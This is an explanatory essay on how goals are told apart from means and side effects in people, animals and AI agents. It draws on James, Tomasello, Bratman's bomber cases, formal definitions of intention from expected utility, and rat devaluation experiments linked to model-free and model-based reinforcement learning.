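# Goals and the Means Used to Reach Them in Humans, Other Animals and Artificial Agents

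## Goals, means and the feedback loop that joins them

A goal is the state an agent is trying to bring about, and a means is the action or plan it uses to get there. Someone who wants a box open can pursue that same goal by cutting it, unlocking it or asking for help. One action can also serve different goals. Psychologists have studied to what extent infants, apes, rats and birds distinguish goals from means, and the same question now arises for computer programs that plan.

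In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890; 1918 printing), the American psychologist William James explained the difference by comparing iron filings with a lover. Filings fly to a nearby magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card and stay there, although a short detour round the edge would bring them to the metal. Romeo, who wants Juliet, also goes straight to her if nothing stands between them, but if there is a wall, he climbs it or finds another way round. He can change his path indefinitely to reach a fixed end, whereas the filings follow a fixed path, and whether it leads to the magnet depends on accident.

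James made the same comparison between air bubbles and a frog under water. Bubbles blown into a pail of water rise to the surface, but if a jar full of water is inverted over the pail, they get stuck beneath its bottom. A frog under the jar also swims straight up, because it needs air, but when it meets the glass it explores, goes back down and comes out around the rim. James called this pattern "the fixed end, the varying means" and made it his criterion of mind, by which anything that pursues a future end and chooses means to it has mentality.

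James knew that a useful outcome was too weak a test of whether something has a goal, since digestion and plant growth are useful and most people suppose that both are automatic. A better test is to disturb the machinery and see whether it still produces the result. His stock case was a headless frog that uses its right foot to wipe acid off its right knee. If that foot is amputated, the frog will often use the left one instead. The physiologists Pflüger and Lewes took this as a sign of purpose, since a shotgun does not switch to its left barrel when the right one is empty. James reported the argument but declined to say whether it succeeded. In his next chapter he compared the regularity of such a frog's movements to that of a jumping-jack on a string, and he conceded that an outside observer might be wholly unable to tell automatic acts from voluntary ones. Varied means are therefore good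 evidence of a goal, but not proof.

### The loop

James wrote that in an intelligent agent the idea of the unrealized end "co-operates" with the conditions to determine what the agent does, but he did not explain how. Half a century later, the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow supplied a mechanism in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). They called behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition that the behaving thing reaches with respect to some other object or event. A torpedo that seeks its target meets this definition, but a clock does not. Although somebody built the clock for a purpose, its hands do not move toward any particular final position.

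The torpedo uses negative feedback, and the clock does not. At each moment, the distance between where the torpedo is and where it should be controls what it does next, and the correction works against the error. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that voluntary human action has the same form. They argued that a person who decides to drink from a glass selects a purpose and does not command certain muscles to contract in a certain order. They supported this with a case where the control breaks down. A machine that chases a moving light may overshoot, receive a stronger signal to turn back, overshoot further the other way, and swing more and more widely until it misses. Some patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the skull, do something very similar when they carry a glass of water to the mouth. They still have the purpose, but their control of the movement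 is faulty, so the hand swings more widely as it approaches the mouth and the water spills.

Feedback need not continue throughout a movement. A snake's strike at a frog is too fast for nerve impulses to travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles before it ends. Rosenblueth and colleagues still counted the strike as purposeful because they required only that signals from the target direct the behaviour at some point, even if only before it starts.

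The American psychologist Michael Tomasello, who compares young children with great apes, built his account of intentional action on this engineering idea. Tomasello, Carpenter and colleagues (2005), in *Understanding and sharing intentions*, listed three components that every self-regulating machine has:

1. a reference value, which serves as the machine's goal;
2. some means of changing its surroundings;
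3. a sensor that registers the surroundings, so that the machine can compare them with the reference value.

A thermostat is a simple example of a feedback loop. Someone sets it to a reference value, *r*, of 25 degrees, and its thermometer registers the current temperature, *p*. The thermostat switches a heater or a cooler on and off according to the difference, *e* = *r* − *p*. If the thermometer reads 22, *e* is 3 and the heater comes on. As the room warms, *p* rises and *e* shrinks, and when *e* reaches zero the heater goes off. If the sun then raises the reading to 27, *e* is −2 and the cooler comes on. The difference between the goal and what the system perceives determines its action, which in turn changes what it perceives.

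A thermostat's feedback loop responds to the temperature its thermometer measures. If someone holds a candle under the thermometer, the thermostat will cool a room that is already cold. Similarly, an animal that does something apparently pointless may be pursuing an ordinary goal based on wrong information.

A thermostat keeps its goal and its means apart in a thin sense, since the dial setting is in one part of the device and the switch is in another. An owner can replace a gas heater with an electric one and leave the setting at 25, or turn the dial to 20 and keep the heater. But the device never compares two ways of warming a room, because the sign of *e* alone determines the action. The filings under the card lack even this separation, since nothing in them registers their distance from the magnet.

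### The closed box

To discuss human action, Tomasello and colleagues moved from the thermostat to a person who faces a closed box and wants it open. They used the example to define their terms, because they thought the word "goal" had caused a good deal of confusion. People use it both for something in the world (the open box) and for something in the person (the representation of an open box that guides her behaviour). Tomasello and colleagues kept *goal* for the representation and called the thing in the world the *desired result*. The two can exist separately. While the box is shut, the person has the goal but the desired result does not yet exist, and if the lock jams for good it never will. If her brother opens the box while she is out of the room, she has the desired result without having done anything, and the loop gives her no reason to act.

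Unlike the thermostat, a person chooses how to pursue her goal before she acts. If she wants a box to be open, she considers what she knows, what she can do and the parts of the situation she sees as relevant, such as the lock on the lid, the scissors on the table and the fact that she has used a key before. She then chooses a plan, which is her *means*. Her choice is rational to the degree that it fits her knowledge, her skills and the situation as she understands it. Once she commits to the plan, she has an *intention*, which the philosopher Michael Bratman defines as a plan of action chosen in pursuit of a goal. Her intention to use the key to open the box therefore includes both the means and the goal.

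Two people can therefore make identical movements and do different things. Someone cutting up a box with scissors may be opening it or making kindling. The scissors move the same way in both cases, and the actions differ only in the goal that each intention contains.

Then the person acts, and the *result* is whatever state the world is in afterwards, including no change. Tomasello and colleagues distinguished three outcomes. In a *success*, the action makes reality match the goal, as when the key turns and the lid comes up. In a *failure*, she does what she planned but reality still does not match the goal, perhaps because the lid sticks after the key turns. In an *accident*, the action causes something she did not intend, such as a scratch on the lid when the key slips. People often feel happy after a success, disappointed after a failure and surprised after an accident. After a failure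 or an accident, they usually keep trying, often in a new way. This feedback loop is the mechanism that produces Romeo's behaviour at the wall.

The thermostat monitors one thing, but the agent in this model monitors three: the current situation, whether she carried out the action she intended, and the result. The second check lets her recognise when she was lucky. If the box slips out of her hands and bursts open on the floor, comparing only the result with the goal would lead her to count this as an ordinary success, but she also knows that she didn't do what she planned. She monitors selectively, too. The colour of the box and the temperature of the room don't affect whether she can open it, so she may not notice them, which is why Tomasello and colleagues wrote of attention and not simply of perception.

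Doing nothing can also be part of the feedback loop. When an agent gets what it wants by keeping still, its stillness is an intentional action, even though an observer who tracked only movements would record nothing.

### Goals above and below

The box example has so far involved one goal and one means, but real action has layers of both. If the person plans to unlock the box, she needs the key, and getting it becomes a goal with its own plan: walk to the drawer, open it, take out the key and come back. At each step she may have several options and has to judge which of them will work. Opening the box can also serve a higher goal. Tomasello and colleagues supposed that the box holds a birthday gift from Uncle Ralph, in which case opening it is only a means of getting the gift she wants.

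| Level | What she is after | What she does to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | to have the gift | open the box |
| Middle | to have the box open | use the key |
| Lowest | to have the key in hand | go to the drawer and take it out |

Opening the box is a means in the first row, and the open box is a goal in the second. Nothing about the box has changed between the rows, so whether opening it counts as a means or a goal depends on the level being considered. An observer can read up the table to learn why she is doing something and down to learn how.

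The layers complicate James's test. He looked for a fixed end and varying means, but what stays fixed depends on the level one examines. If the drawer is empty and she tries the shelf, she still plans to use a key and has only changed where she searches. If she gives up on the key and takes the scissors, she has dropped that plan but still wants to open the box. If Uncle Ralph arrives with a second copy of the gift, she may lose interest in the box. An experimenter who blocks one route and sees an animal take another has shown flexibility at one level, but the animal may still be rigid at the level above.

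At the bottom of the hierarchy, the action itself may be the goal. A dancer's goal can be to perform certain movements without affecting the surroundings. The state an agent seeks to bring about may include its own actions, or actions it performs with somebody else.

### Having the distinction and understanding it in others

The discussion so far describes how an agent acts. Tomasello and colleagues wrote that many organisms produce intentional actions, but they said they wanted to find out whether an agent understands that *others* act in this way. They built their model to study what an observer understands when she watches someone else.

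The observer can see the closed box, the lock, the other person's hands at work, the direction of their gaze, the result and perhaps a frown, but not the goal, the options considered or the choice. To understand the action, she has to suppose that the other person has a goal, which she may not share, and that the movements serve it.

Separating one's own goals from one's means and understanding that separation in others are different capacities, so they need different tests. To test the first, an experimenter changes the agent's circumstances and watches what it does, as with the card, the wall and the inverted jar. To test the second, the experimenter has the agent watch another agent and records what it expects or how it responds. Passing one test does not show that an agent would pass the other. James's frog finds its way out from under the jar, but nobody would conclude that it knows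 what a second frog under a second jar is trying to do. Conversely, a program might be very good at sorting films of people by what the people are trying to achieve, without ever having acted toward a goal of its own.

In human infants, pursuing goals and understanding other people's goals do seem to be connected. Tomasello (2023), in *Having Intentions, Understanding Intentions, and Understanding Communicative Intentions*, argued that young children come to understand other people as intentional agents largely because their own actions have begun to be intentional. Experiments with "sticky mittens" give the idea some support. The review *Infants’ Understanding of Object-Directed Action* describes how three-month-olds, who had little practice in reaching and grasping, wore Velcro mittens and played with objects that stuck to them. The infants then watched an adult in the same kind of mitten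 reach for an object. After the objects had changed places, the infants expected the adult to reach for the same object as before. Infants without this practice showed no such expectation, even if they had watched other people use the mittens. What the infants gained from the practice is open to dispute. Tomasello and colleagues interpret the usual version of this reaching test cautiously, since an infant can expect a hand to return to the same object without any idea that the person is checking for success.

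Researchers have since asked the same question about actions with more than one step. When infants learn to use one object to get at another, their attention moves from the means to the more distant goal. In *Shifting goals*, Gerson, Mahajan and colleagues (2015) trained eight-month-olds in such actions to find out whether their attention shifts in the same way when they watch somebody else. *Infant action understanding* examines how infants' existing skill interacts with brief laboratory training. Both designs measure what infants can do separately from what they understand of another person's action, which is necessary to find out whether ability affects understanding.

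In human development, pursuing goals flexibly is linked to ascribing goals to others, but this link does not carry over to other species or to machines. A rat might pursue its goals flexibly all its life without ever ascribing one to another rat. Tomasello later classified agents by how they act, whereas the experiments in which an infant or an ape watches an adult struggle with a container concern what the watcher understands.

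## Telling an end from a means and from a side effect

A child who cuts open a box with her new scissors may only want it open, or she may want to cut it open herself. Her movements are the same in both cases. Tomasello and colleagues thought it easy to find out which she wants by opening the box before she gets to it. She will be happy if she only wanted it open, but unhappy if she wanted to open it with her scissors.

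A counterfactual test of whether an agent is acting to produce a result is to suppose that the result will come about whatever the agent does, and then work out whether the agent would still act. If the guarantee would make the action pointless, the agent was acting to produce that result. Researchers on animal learning use a related method, outcome devaluation, in which they make the result worthless instead of guaranteeing it.

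### Two children and one box

Suppose an open box is worth 10 each to Mia and Nora, a closed one is worth nothing to either, and the effort of cutting subtracts 1 for each of them. Mia gets nothing out of the cutting itself, but Nora enjoys it, and the enjoyment is worth 3 to her.

| Situation and choice | Mia | Nora |
|---|---|---|
| Box shut, she cuts it | 10 − 1 + 0 = 9 | 10 − 1 + 3 = 12 |
| Box shut, she leaves it | 0 | 0 |
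| Box already open, she cuts it anyway | 10 − 1 + 0 = 9 | 10 − 1 + 3 = 12 |
| Box already open, she leaves it | 10 | 10 |

While the box is shut, both children cut it, so an observer can't tell them apart. If someone has already opened it, Mia leaves it alone, because 10 is more than 9, but Nora still cuts up the cardboard, because 12 is more than 10.

The numbers also fit the feelings that Tomasello and colleagues described. Mia is better off by 1 if she finds the box open. Nora loses nothing as long as there is cardboard left to cut. But suppose Nora enjoys *opening* boxes with scissors. If the box is already open, she can't do that, so she gets 10 instead of the 12 she expected and no longer has a reason to cut anything. Both girls would then leave the box alone, and an experimenter would have to look at their faces to tell them apart.

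Cutting also leaves scraps of cardboard on the floor. Mia would still cut the box if the scraps were already there, so they are a side effect. She wouldn't cut it if it were already open, so the cutting is only a means. The same test applies to the open box. If someone handed her the gift from inside and she no longer cared whether the box was open, then the open box was only a means too.

### Plans and side effects

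The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intention distinguishes three uses of the word: intending to do something in the future, acting with a further intention, and doing something intentionally. The counterfactual test concerns acting with a further intention, such as cutting in order to open. Bratman started from plans for the future. According to the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* piece on his *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, he holds that a plan governs what a person does after adopting it, and that she needs a special reason to give it up. The plan may be sketchy at first, but she has to fill in the steps in time, and she must be able to carry out all her plans together.

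Unlike a mere expectation, an intention therefore gives the agent the problem of finding a means, rules out conflicting plans, and normally leads her to try. Bratman used two imaginary pilots to show the difference, in a passage that The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reproduces. Both want to weaken an enemy. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school to terrorise the population by killing the children. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant. He knows that the bombs will also destroy the school next door and kill the children inside, but after worrying about this, he has decided that destroying the plant outweighs this harm. The deaths are a means for Terror Bomber and an expected side effect for Strategic Bomber.

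Suppose both men learn that the school will be empty on the day of the raid. Terror Bomber must find another day or another school. Strategic Bomber can go ahead as planned, and is presumably relieved. Terror Bomber also can't consistently agree to a second operation that would lead the enemy to evacuate its children. If his bombs miss the school, he has a reason to go back, whereas Strategic Bomber would go back only if he missed the plant.

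The counterfactual test gives the same answer. If the children were going to die anyway, with the same effect on the population, Terror Bomber would have no reason to bomb, but Strategic Bomber would still need to destroy the plant. If the enemy surrendered before the raid, Terror Bomber would have no reason to kill anyone, so the deaths are not his final goal.

Philosophers have argued about such cases mainly because of the doctrine of double effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a side effect of doing good when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. Bratman was more interested in the pilots' psychology, but Di Nucci points out in *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect* that the description of it is incomplete. If both pilots have the same beliefs about what weakens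 an enemy, it is unclear why Terror Bomber targets the children at all. The counterfactual test depends on such beliefs, because what a pilot would do if the deaths were certain depends on what else he thinks his bombs would achieve.

Peet's *Contrastive Intentions* describes a case in which a means is harder to tell from a side effect. A billionaire pays Ben to pump poisonous gas into a house. Ben discovers a family inside and doesn't want to kill them, but he wants the money, so he keeps pumping and they die. By Bratman's three marks, Ben doesn't intend their deaths. He doesn't have to work out how to kill them, he is free to take any option that would spare them, and he isn't trying to kill them. Yet he thinks seriously about what the gas will do and decides to continue. If people decide on whole scenarios, including the consequences they foresee, and if deciding to do something means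 forming an intention to do it, then Ben does intend to kill the family.

Bratman agreed that people decide on whole scenarios, but argued that an intention can leave out a part of the scenario that conflicts with a standing commitment, such as a commitment not to kill innocent people. Peet objects that people make exceptions to their commitments, as when someone who always wears a seat belt leaves it off once, and Ben may have made an exception. Peet proposes instead that an intention involves a comparison. Ben intends to kill the family *rather than stop pumping*, but he doesn't intend to kill them *rather than let them live*, since he would gladly take the money and spare them.

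### The formal definitions

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, also made intention depend on the alternatives. They assumed an agent who picks the action with the highest expected utility. To calculate this, the agent takes each way the world might be, multiplies the value of the result by its probability, and adds up the products. On their definition, an agent who does *a* intends to affect a set of variables *O* if there is a set *O*′, containing *O* and possibly more, for which

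*EU*(*a*) ≤ *EU*(*a*′, with *O*′ as *a* would have left it)

Here *EU* is expected utility, *a* is the action the agent chose, and *a*′ is the best alternative in a "reference set" that the person applying the definition must specify. On the right-hand side, the agent does *a*′, but the variables in *O*′ take the values that *a* would have given them. If the inequality holds, she would have been at least as well off, in expectation, doing *a*′ with those values guaranteed. *O*′ must also be minimal, meaning that no smaller set inside it satisfies the inequality.

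For Mia, *a* is cutting and *a*′ is leaving the box alone. Cutting gives her 9. Leaving the box alone gives her 0 if nothing is held fixed and 10 if the box is open anyway. Since 9 ≤ 10, she intends to affect whether the box is open. The scraps on the floor don't satisfy the inequality by themselves, because she would still get 0 if she left the box alone and only the scraps were guaranteed. The box and scraps together do satisfy it, but the minimality condition excludes the scraps because the box is enough by itself.

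Whether an outcome counts as intended can depend on the reference set, the alternatives with which the action is compared. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagined a man who takes a job that pays $1,000, which is worth 5 to him, and impresses his girlfriend, which is worth 3. The effort of working subtracts 1, so he gets 7. If the alternative is not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. If the alternative is a job with the same pay that would please his parents, which he values at 2, he intends only to impress his girlfriend, because he would have had the money either way. The same applies to means. If a child uses scissors to open a box, comparing that with doing nothing shows that she wants the box open. We can learn why she prefers scissors by comparing them with another tool, such as a key.

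Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also distinguished intending to affect a variable from intending a particular outcome. A surgeon who operates on a patient with lung cancer intends to affect whether the patient lives, but if the patient dies, the surgeon didn't intend that. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore added that an agent intends to *bring about* a value of a variable only if she thinks it possible and no other possible value has a higher expected utility. They admitted that this fits actions whose outcomes depend on chance badly. Someone who buys a lottery ticket hopes to win the top prize, but it would be odd to say that she intends to.

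Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, found a worse problem with the rule about the best outcome. In their example, a program recommends videos and gains utility whenever its user keeps watching. It gains the most when the user falls asleep with the app running, which it can't make him do. Under the rule, the program intends him to watch in the cases where he falls asleep. It doesn't intend him to watch in the cases where its recommendations keep him awake and watching, although that is why it made them.

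Ward and colleagues dealt with this by specifying *when* an outcome is held fixed. Their condition is

*E*(*U* under π) ≤ *E*(*U* under π̂, with *Y* as under π in the settings *W*)

*E* is the expected value and *U* is the agent's total utility. The agent follows the policy π, a rule that gives an action for each situation, and π̂ is another policy it could have followed. *Y* is a set of variables that includes the outcome in question. A setting is one way everything outside the model might turn out. For each variable in *Y*, *W* lists the settings in which that variable keeps the value it would have had under π. Neither *Y* nor any of the lists in *W* may contain more than is needed for the inequality to hold. The agent intentionally causes an outcome in a given setting only if that setting is on the outcome's list. Settings in which the user falls asleep are never on the list, because he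 would have "watched" whatever the program recommended.

Under this definition, an agent intends the means as well as the goals they serve. Ward and colleagues give the example of a robot that fetches beans to make coffee. It intends to get the beans, because it wouldn't fetch them if they were already in the machine. Side effects don't count as intended, but the definition doesn't distinguish final goals from instrumental ones. To do that, we have to return to the question about the gift and ask whether the robot would still want beans if it had the coffee.

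### Hard cases

The simple form of the test fails when an action has two sufficient reasons. Nora would cut a shut box just to have it open, which would leave her with 9, or just for the fun of cutting, which would leave her with 2. If the box were already open, she would still cut for fun, and if she could have the fun without cutting, she would still cut to open the box. The test therefore gives the absurd result that she intends neither. For this reason, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allowed *O*′ to be larger than *O*. Cutting is worth 12 to Nora. Leaving the box is worth 10 if it is open anyway, 3 if she has only the fun, and 13 if she has both. Only the pair satisfies the inequality, so she intends both.

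The larger set also covers reasons that are too weak to motivate an action alone. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, but she would keep her money if she could get only one of these. She intends all three. She also ends up on the charity's mailing list, but she doesn't intend that, because the set must be minimal and the other three results are enough to explain her choice.

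Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition still has an odd implication when one reason for acting causes another. Suppose studying lowers a student's utility by 1 but gets her good grades worth 10, and the grades get her a job worth 10, for a total of 19. If she were guaranteed the job but not the grades, she would have only 10 without studying, so she would still study. If she were guaranteed the grades, she would get the job too and have 20 without studying. Guaranteeing the grades is therefore enough to remove her reason to study, and the definition implies that she doesn't intend to get the job. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner repaired this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment she gets from her grades. Guaranteeing both the accomplishment and the job would give her 20 without studying, and guaranteeing only one of them would not, so the job now counts as intended. Whether she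 intends to get the job thus depends on how the modeller describes her, even though she is the same student in both models.

An action that is its own goal poses a different problem. The test keeps the result and removes the action, but if a dancer's goal is to perform a step, removing the action removes the result as well. Someone else could move her limbs through the same positions, but she wouldn't be dancing. Adding a variable for her satisfaction, like the 3 points for Nora's enjoyment, would make the step a means to a feeling, and she may care more about the step. It seems better to rule out other goals. If she would still dance when she was certain to get her fee, exercise and applause without it, she probably wants the step itself. This conclusion could still be wrong, because she may have a reason that nobody thought of.

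The hardest case is a means so close to its result that the two seem inseparable. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett argued that Terror Bomber doesn't need the civilians to be dead, only to look dead. Delaney (2006), in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, replied that the pilot still has to produce that appearance, and that killing is the means he has chosen. But Delaney thought this reply doesn't work for a case from Mark Johnston. An enemy in an impregnable fortress can see only screens that register whether nuclear weapons have exploded over civilian targets, and will surrender if they have. The attackers need the explosions, but the deaths contribute nothing to the surrender. If the civilians were certain to die anyway, the attackers would still have to set off the bombs. By the counterfactual test, the deaths are therefore a side effect, which is hard to believe.

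Delaney's answer builds on Philippa Foot's idea of "closeness". If trapped safe-crackers decide to dismember a man who is blocking their air supply, they would sound strange claiming that they didn't intend to kill him. Delaney suggests that when two effects are this close, either a single intention covers both or a rational agent can't intend one without the other. He admits that nobody has found a precise standard for how close the effects must be. Warren Quinn answered differently, according to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. He accepted that the harm in some of these cases is arguably not intended, and based the moral difference on whether the harmful agency is direct or indirect.

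The formal definitions are difficult to apply because what counts as intended can depend on the choice of variables in the model. In one version of the trolley problem, an agent diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where hitting one man will stop it before it reaches five others. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that the agent intended only to hit the man if the model has separate variables for hitting him and for his death, but intended to kill him if a single variable covers both. They thought the single variable appropriate for an agent who can't imagine hitting the man without killing him.

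People's judgements about these cases may also reflect blame. Kelley (2026), in *The Normative Function of Intentional Action*, describes the well-documented Knobe effect: people are more likely to call a bad effect intentional than a good one, even when the agent seems to have had the same control over both. This is a reason to trust intuitions about the box cases more than intuitions about the bomber cases. Kelley adds that whole classes of counterexamples have been found to precise conditions for intentional action, including counterfactual ones. According to Bumpus (2000), in *Aiming and Intending*, Bennett similarly gave up his counterfactual criterion as an analysis of intending something as a means, but kept its question as the best hope of telling the two bombers apart.

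### Applying the test to behaviour

An observer rarely knows what an agent's options are worth to it, so Ward and colleagues also gave a behavioural definition that requires no utilities. The observer fixes an outcome in the agent's surroundings and sees whether the agent's policy changes. Ward and colleagues proved that this definition agrees with their other one if the agent chooses a best policy whatever anyone changes in its surroundings, and departs from the alternative only to gain strictly more utility.

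The observer must also understand the situation as the agent does. In an old philosophical example, Louis sets out to kill his uncle, gets so nervous on the way that he loses control of his car, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't run him over on purpose. An observer who knew only who the victim was and what Louis wanted would wrongly conclude that he did.

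Similar mistakes are possible with the box. If a child keeps cutting after someone has opened it, she may enjoy cutting, as Nora does. Or she may not have noticed that it is open, or she may have cut up so many boxes that seeing one is enough to make her cut.

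## Goal-directed action and habit

When a child cuts up a box only because she has cut up many before, psychologists who study learning call her action a *habit*. A cue triggers the action because the action earned a reward when the cue was present before, regardless of what its outcome is worth now. A *goal-directed action* depends on the current value of its outcome and on the belief that the action causes that outcome. As long as boxes still hold things she wants, an observer can't tell whether her cutting is habitual or goal-directed.

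*GOALIATH*, a theory of goal-directed behaviour, summarises two criteria that the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed in 1990. An animal meets the *belief criterion* if it gives evidence of knowing how its behaviour is related to the outcome, and the *desire criterion* if it gives evidence of wanting the outcome. Its behaviour counts as goal-directed only if it meets both. For example, a rat has a reason to press a lever for food only if it wants the food and knows that pressing the lever produces it.

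Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, argued that watching animals in their natural surroundings can't show whether they meet these criteria. Evolution has fitted animals to those surroundings, so even automatic behaviour looks rational there. An experimenter has to test them by changing either how much the animal values the outcome or whether the action produces it. Tomasello uses "goal-directed" more broadly, for any creature that acts, perceives the result and adjusts until its goal is met, and such a creature could fail both tests.

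### Spoiling the food

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, changed what the outcome was worth. They did this in four steps:

1. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food. They also gave the rats another type of food, which came whether or not they pressed. In one experiment the two foods came on separate days, and in a second experiment they alternated within each session.
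2. They gave the rats an aversion to one of the foods. For the experimental group it was the food they had earned by pressing, and for the control group it was the free food.
3. They let the rats press the lever again, but no food came.
4. They made pressing pay again, and confirmed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong.

In both experiments, rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less in step 3 than rats with an aversion to the free food. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) report in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* that the earned food was sucrose pellets. The rats acquired the aversion over several sessions in which they ate the pellets and were then injected with lithium chloride, which made them ill.

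The free food rules out the possibility that illness simply makes rats less active, since both groups had been ill. Withholding food in step 3 is just as important, because if each press had produced a disgusting pellet, even a rat pressing out of habit would have learned to stop. These rats had never received a pellet they disliked after pressing the lever. They had learned separately that pressing brings pellets and that the pellets are bad, and their pressing reflected both. On an older theory of learning, a reward only strengthens the connection between the sight of the lever and the press, and the rat learns nothing about which food the press produces. That theory does not explain why the two groups differed.

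### Tasting it again

Later experiments showed that illness alone may not make rats press less. Balleine and Dickinson trained thirsty rats to press a lever for sucrose in a single session and made them ill straight afterwards. When the rats could next press the lever, which no longer delivered sucrose, only those that had tasted sucrose again since the illness pressed less. The proposed explanation is that the illness creates a latent link between the sucrose and feeling sick, but the rat finds out that it dislikes the sucrose only when it next tastes it. Similarly, someone who fell ill after eating oysters might still look forward to them until tasting them again.

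Heyes and Dickinson described the same effect with thirst. Rats change how much they press for a sucrose solution when they are thirsty instead of hungry, but only if they have previously had the sucrose solution and food pellets while thirsty. A researcher who had not given them that experience would see no change and might wrongly conclude that the rats were pressing out of habit.

Rescorla got a different result when he trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another, and then paired one of the foods with illness once. The rats did less of the action that had earned that food, even though they had not tasted it since the pairing.

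Balleine and colleagues thought the difference might depend on how close an action is to the food. In their earlier experiments, the rats had to press a lever and then push open a panel to reach the food. After the illness, they pushed the panel less even without tasting the food again, but they pressed the lever just as much. Rescorla's apparatus had no panel. To test their idea, Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to press a lever and pull a chain for sucrose, half in that order and half in the reverse. Eight rats received the injection straight after the sucrose session, and eight received it six hours later, too late to put them off the sucrose.

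The next day, with no sucrose available, the rats that had been injected immediately did less of the later action than the other group, but just as much of the earlier one. In a second experiment, all the rats received the injection immediately, and half of them then tasted the sucrose again while the others had water. Tasting the sucrose reduced the earlier action but not the later one. Balleine and colleagues concluded that actions close to the food depend partly on cues associated with it, whereas earlier actions depend on what the animal has learned from experience about the food's value.

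### Does the action make a difference?

To test the belief, an experimenter leaves the food as it is and changes whether pressing produces it. Psychologists often measure the strength of that relation by a difference between two probabilities:

Δ*P* = *P*(outcome given the action) − *P*(outcome without the action)

Suppose a rat has a 0.8 chance of food in a minute when it presses a lever and no chance in a minute when it doesn't. Δ*P*, the difference between these chances, is 0.8 − 0 = 0.8. The experimenter then adds free food, so that a minute without pressing also brings food with a chance of 0.8, and Δ*P* falls to 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. Food still follows pressing as often as before and tastes as good, but pressing no longer makes food more likely. A rat that presses because it believes pressing causes food should therefore stop, while a rat whose pressing depends only on how often food follows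 a press should carry on.

Free food also makes a rat less hungry and gives it a reason to stay near the food tray, so a fall in pressing doesn't prove that the rat has noticed the change in Δ*P*. *The three principles of action* describes a stricter test, in which the action cancels the food. If pressing lowers the chance of food to 0 and not pressing leaves it at 0.8, Δ*P* is −0.8.

Heyes and Dickinson described a pigeon that failed a test of this kind. The pigeon had come to peck at a small visual signal that regularly came before food. Then pecking at the signal cancelled the food, and the pecking died out because food no longer followed the signal. Once the pigeon stopped pecking, food followed the signal again and the pecking resumed. The pigeon went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

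Their critics, Allen and Bekoff, had suggested that an animal in this position might still believe that approaching food brings food, because it sometimes gets food. Heyes and Dickinson replied that a belief that pecking causes food can't explain why the pigeon resumed pecking after it had received food for *not* pecking.

### Long training

Adams (1982) reported that rats' sensitivity to devaluation depends on how long they have trained. As De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) summarise in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, rats press less for a devalued food after moderate training but keep pressing for it after extensive training. This is the classic evidence that repetition turns a goal-directed action into a habit.

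One explanation is based on Δ*P*. A rat that presses at a high, steady rate rarely experiences what happens when it doesn't press, so it has little evidence that pressing makes a difference. If this is right, a rat that divides its time between two actions should find it easier to keep track of what each one does. De Wit and colleagues report that in Kosaki and Dickinson (2010), *Choice and contingency in the development of behavioral autonomy during instrumental conditioning*, rats that had a choice of responses during training did remain goal-directed even after extensive training.

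How an action is rewarded also affects whether it becomes a habit. Rats are less sensitive to devaluation if food becomes available after a certain time than if it comes after a certain number of presses. When availability depends on time, extra presses produce little extra food. Colwill and Rescorla (1985) found that instrumental responding remained sensitive to devaluation after extensive training, so the number of repetitions doesn't determine by itself whether an action becomes a habit.

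### Stored values and planning

Reinforcement learning, the theory of how an agent can learn from rewards, can make the contrast between goal-directed action and habit exact. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes *model-free* methods, which can store a value for each action, from *model-based* methods, which use a model of the world to predict the results of each action.

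Suppose a pellet is worth 1 and a press has a 0.8 chance of producing one. A simple controller with stored values updates the value of pressing, *Q*, after each press:

*Q* ← *Q* + η(*r* − *Q*)

Here *r* is the reward the press earned, 1 or 0, and η is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The full version also adds the value of later rewards. If η is small, *Q* settles close to 0.8 after many presses. The rat then eats pellets in its home cage and falls ill. *Q* stays at 0.8 because the rat isn't pressing the lever, so when it returns to the lever, it presses as it did before. If η is 0.1, two presses without food reduce *Q* to 0.72 and then 0.648, but they would do so even if the pellets were still good.

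A controller that plans keeps the chance of food separate from its value and multiplies them when it has to choose. Before the illness, it gets 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. After it learns that the pellets are worth nothing, it gets 0.8 × 0 = 0 and stops at once, without having to try the lever. Researchers have also proposed devaluation tests for machines, where the control can be an identical copy of the machine. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) recommends this baseline for machine experiments in general.

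Free food distinguishes the two controllers less sharply. It arrives while the rat is near the lever, so a controller with stored values can learn that waiting is also worth 0.8. If pressing takes effort, that controller will gradually stop pressing, even though it has no model of what causes the food.

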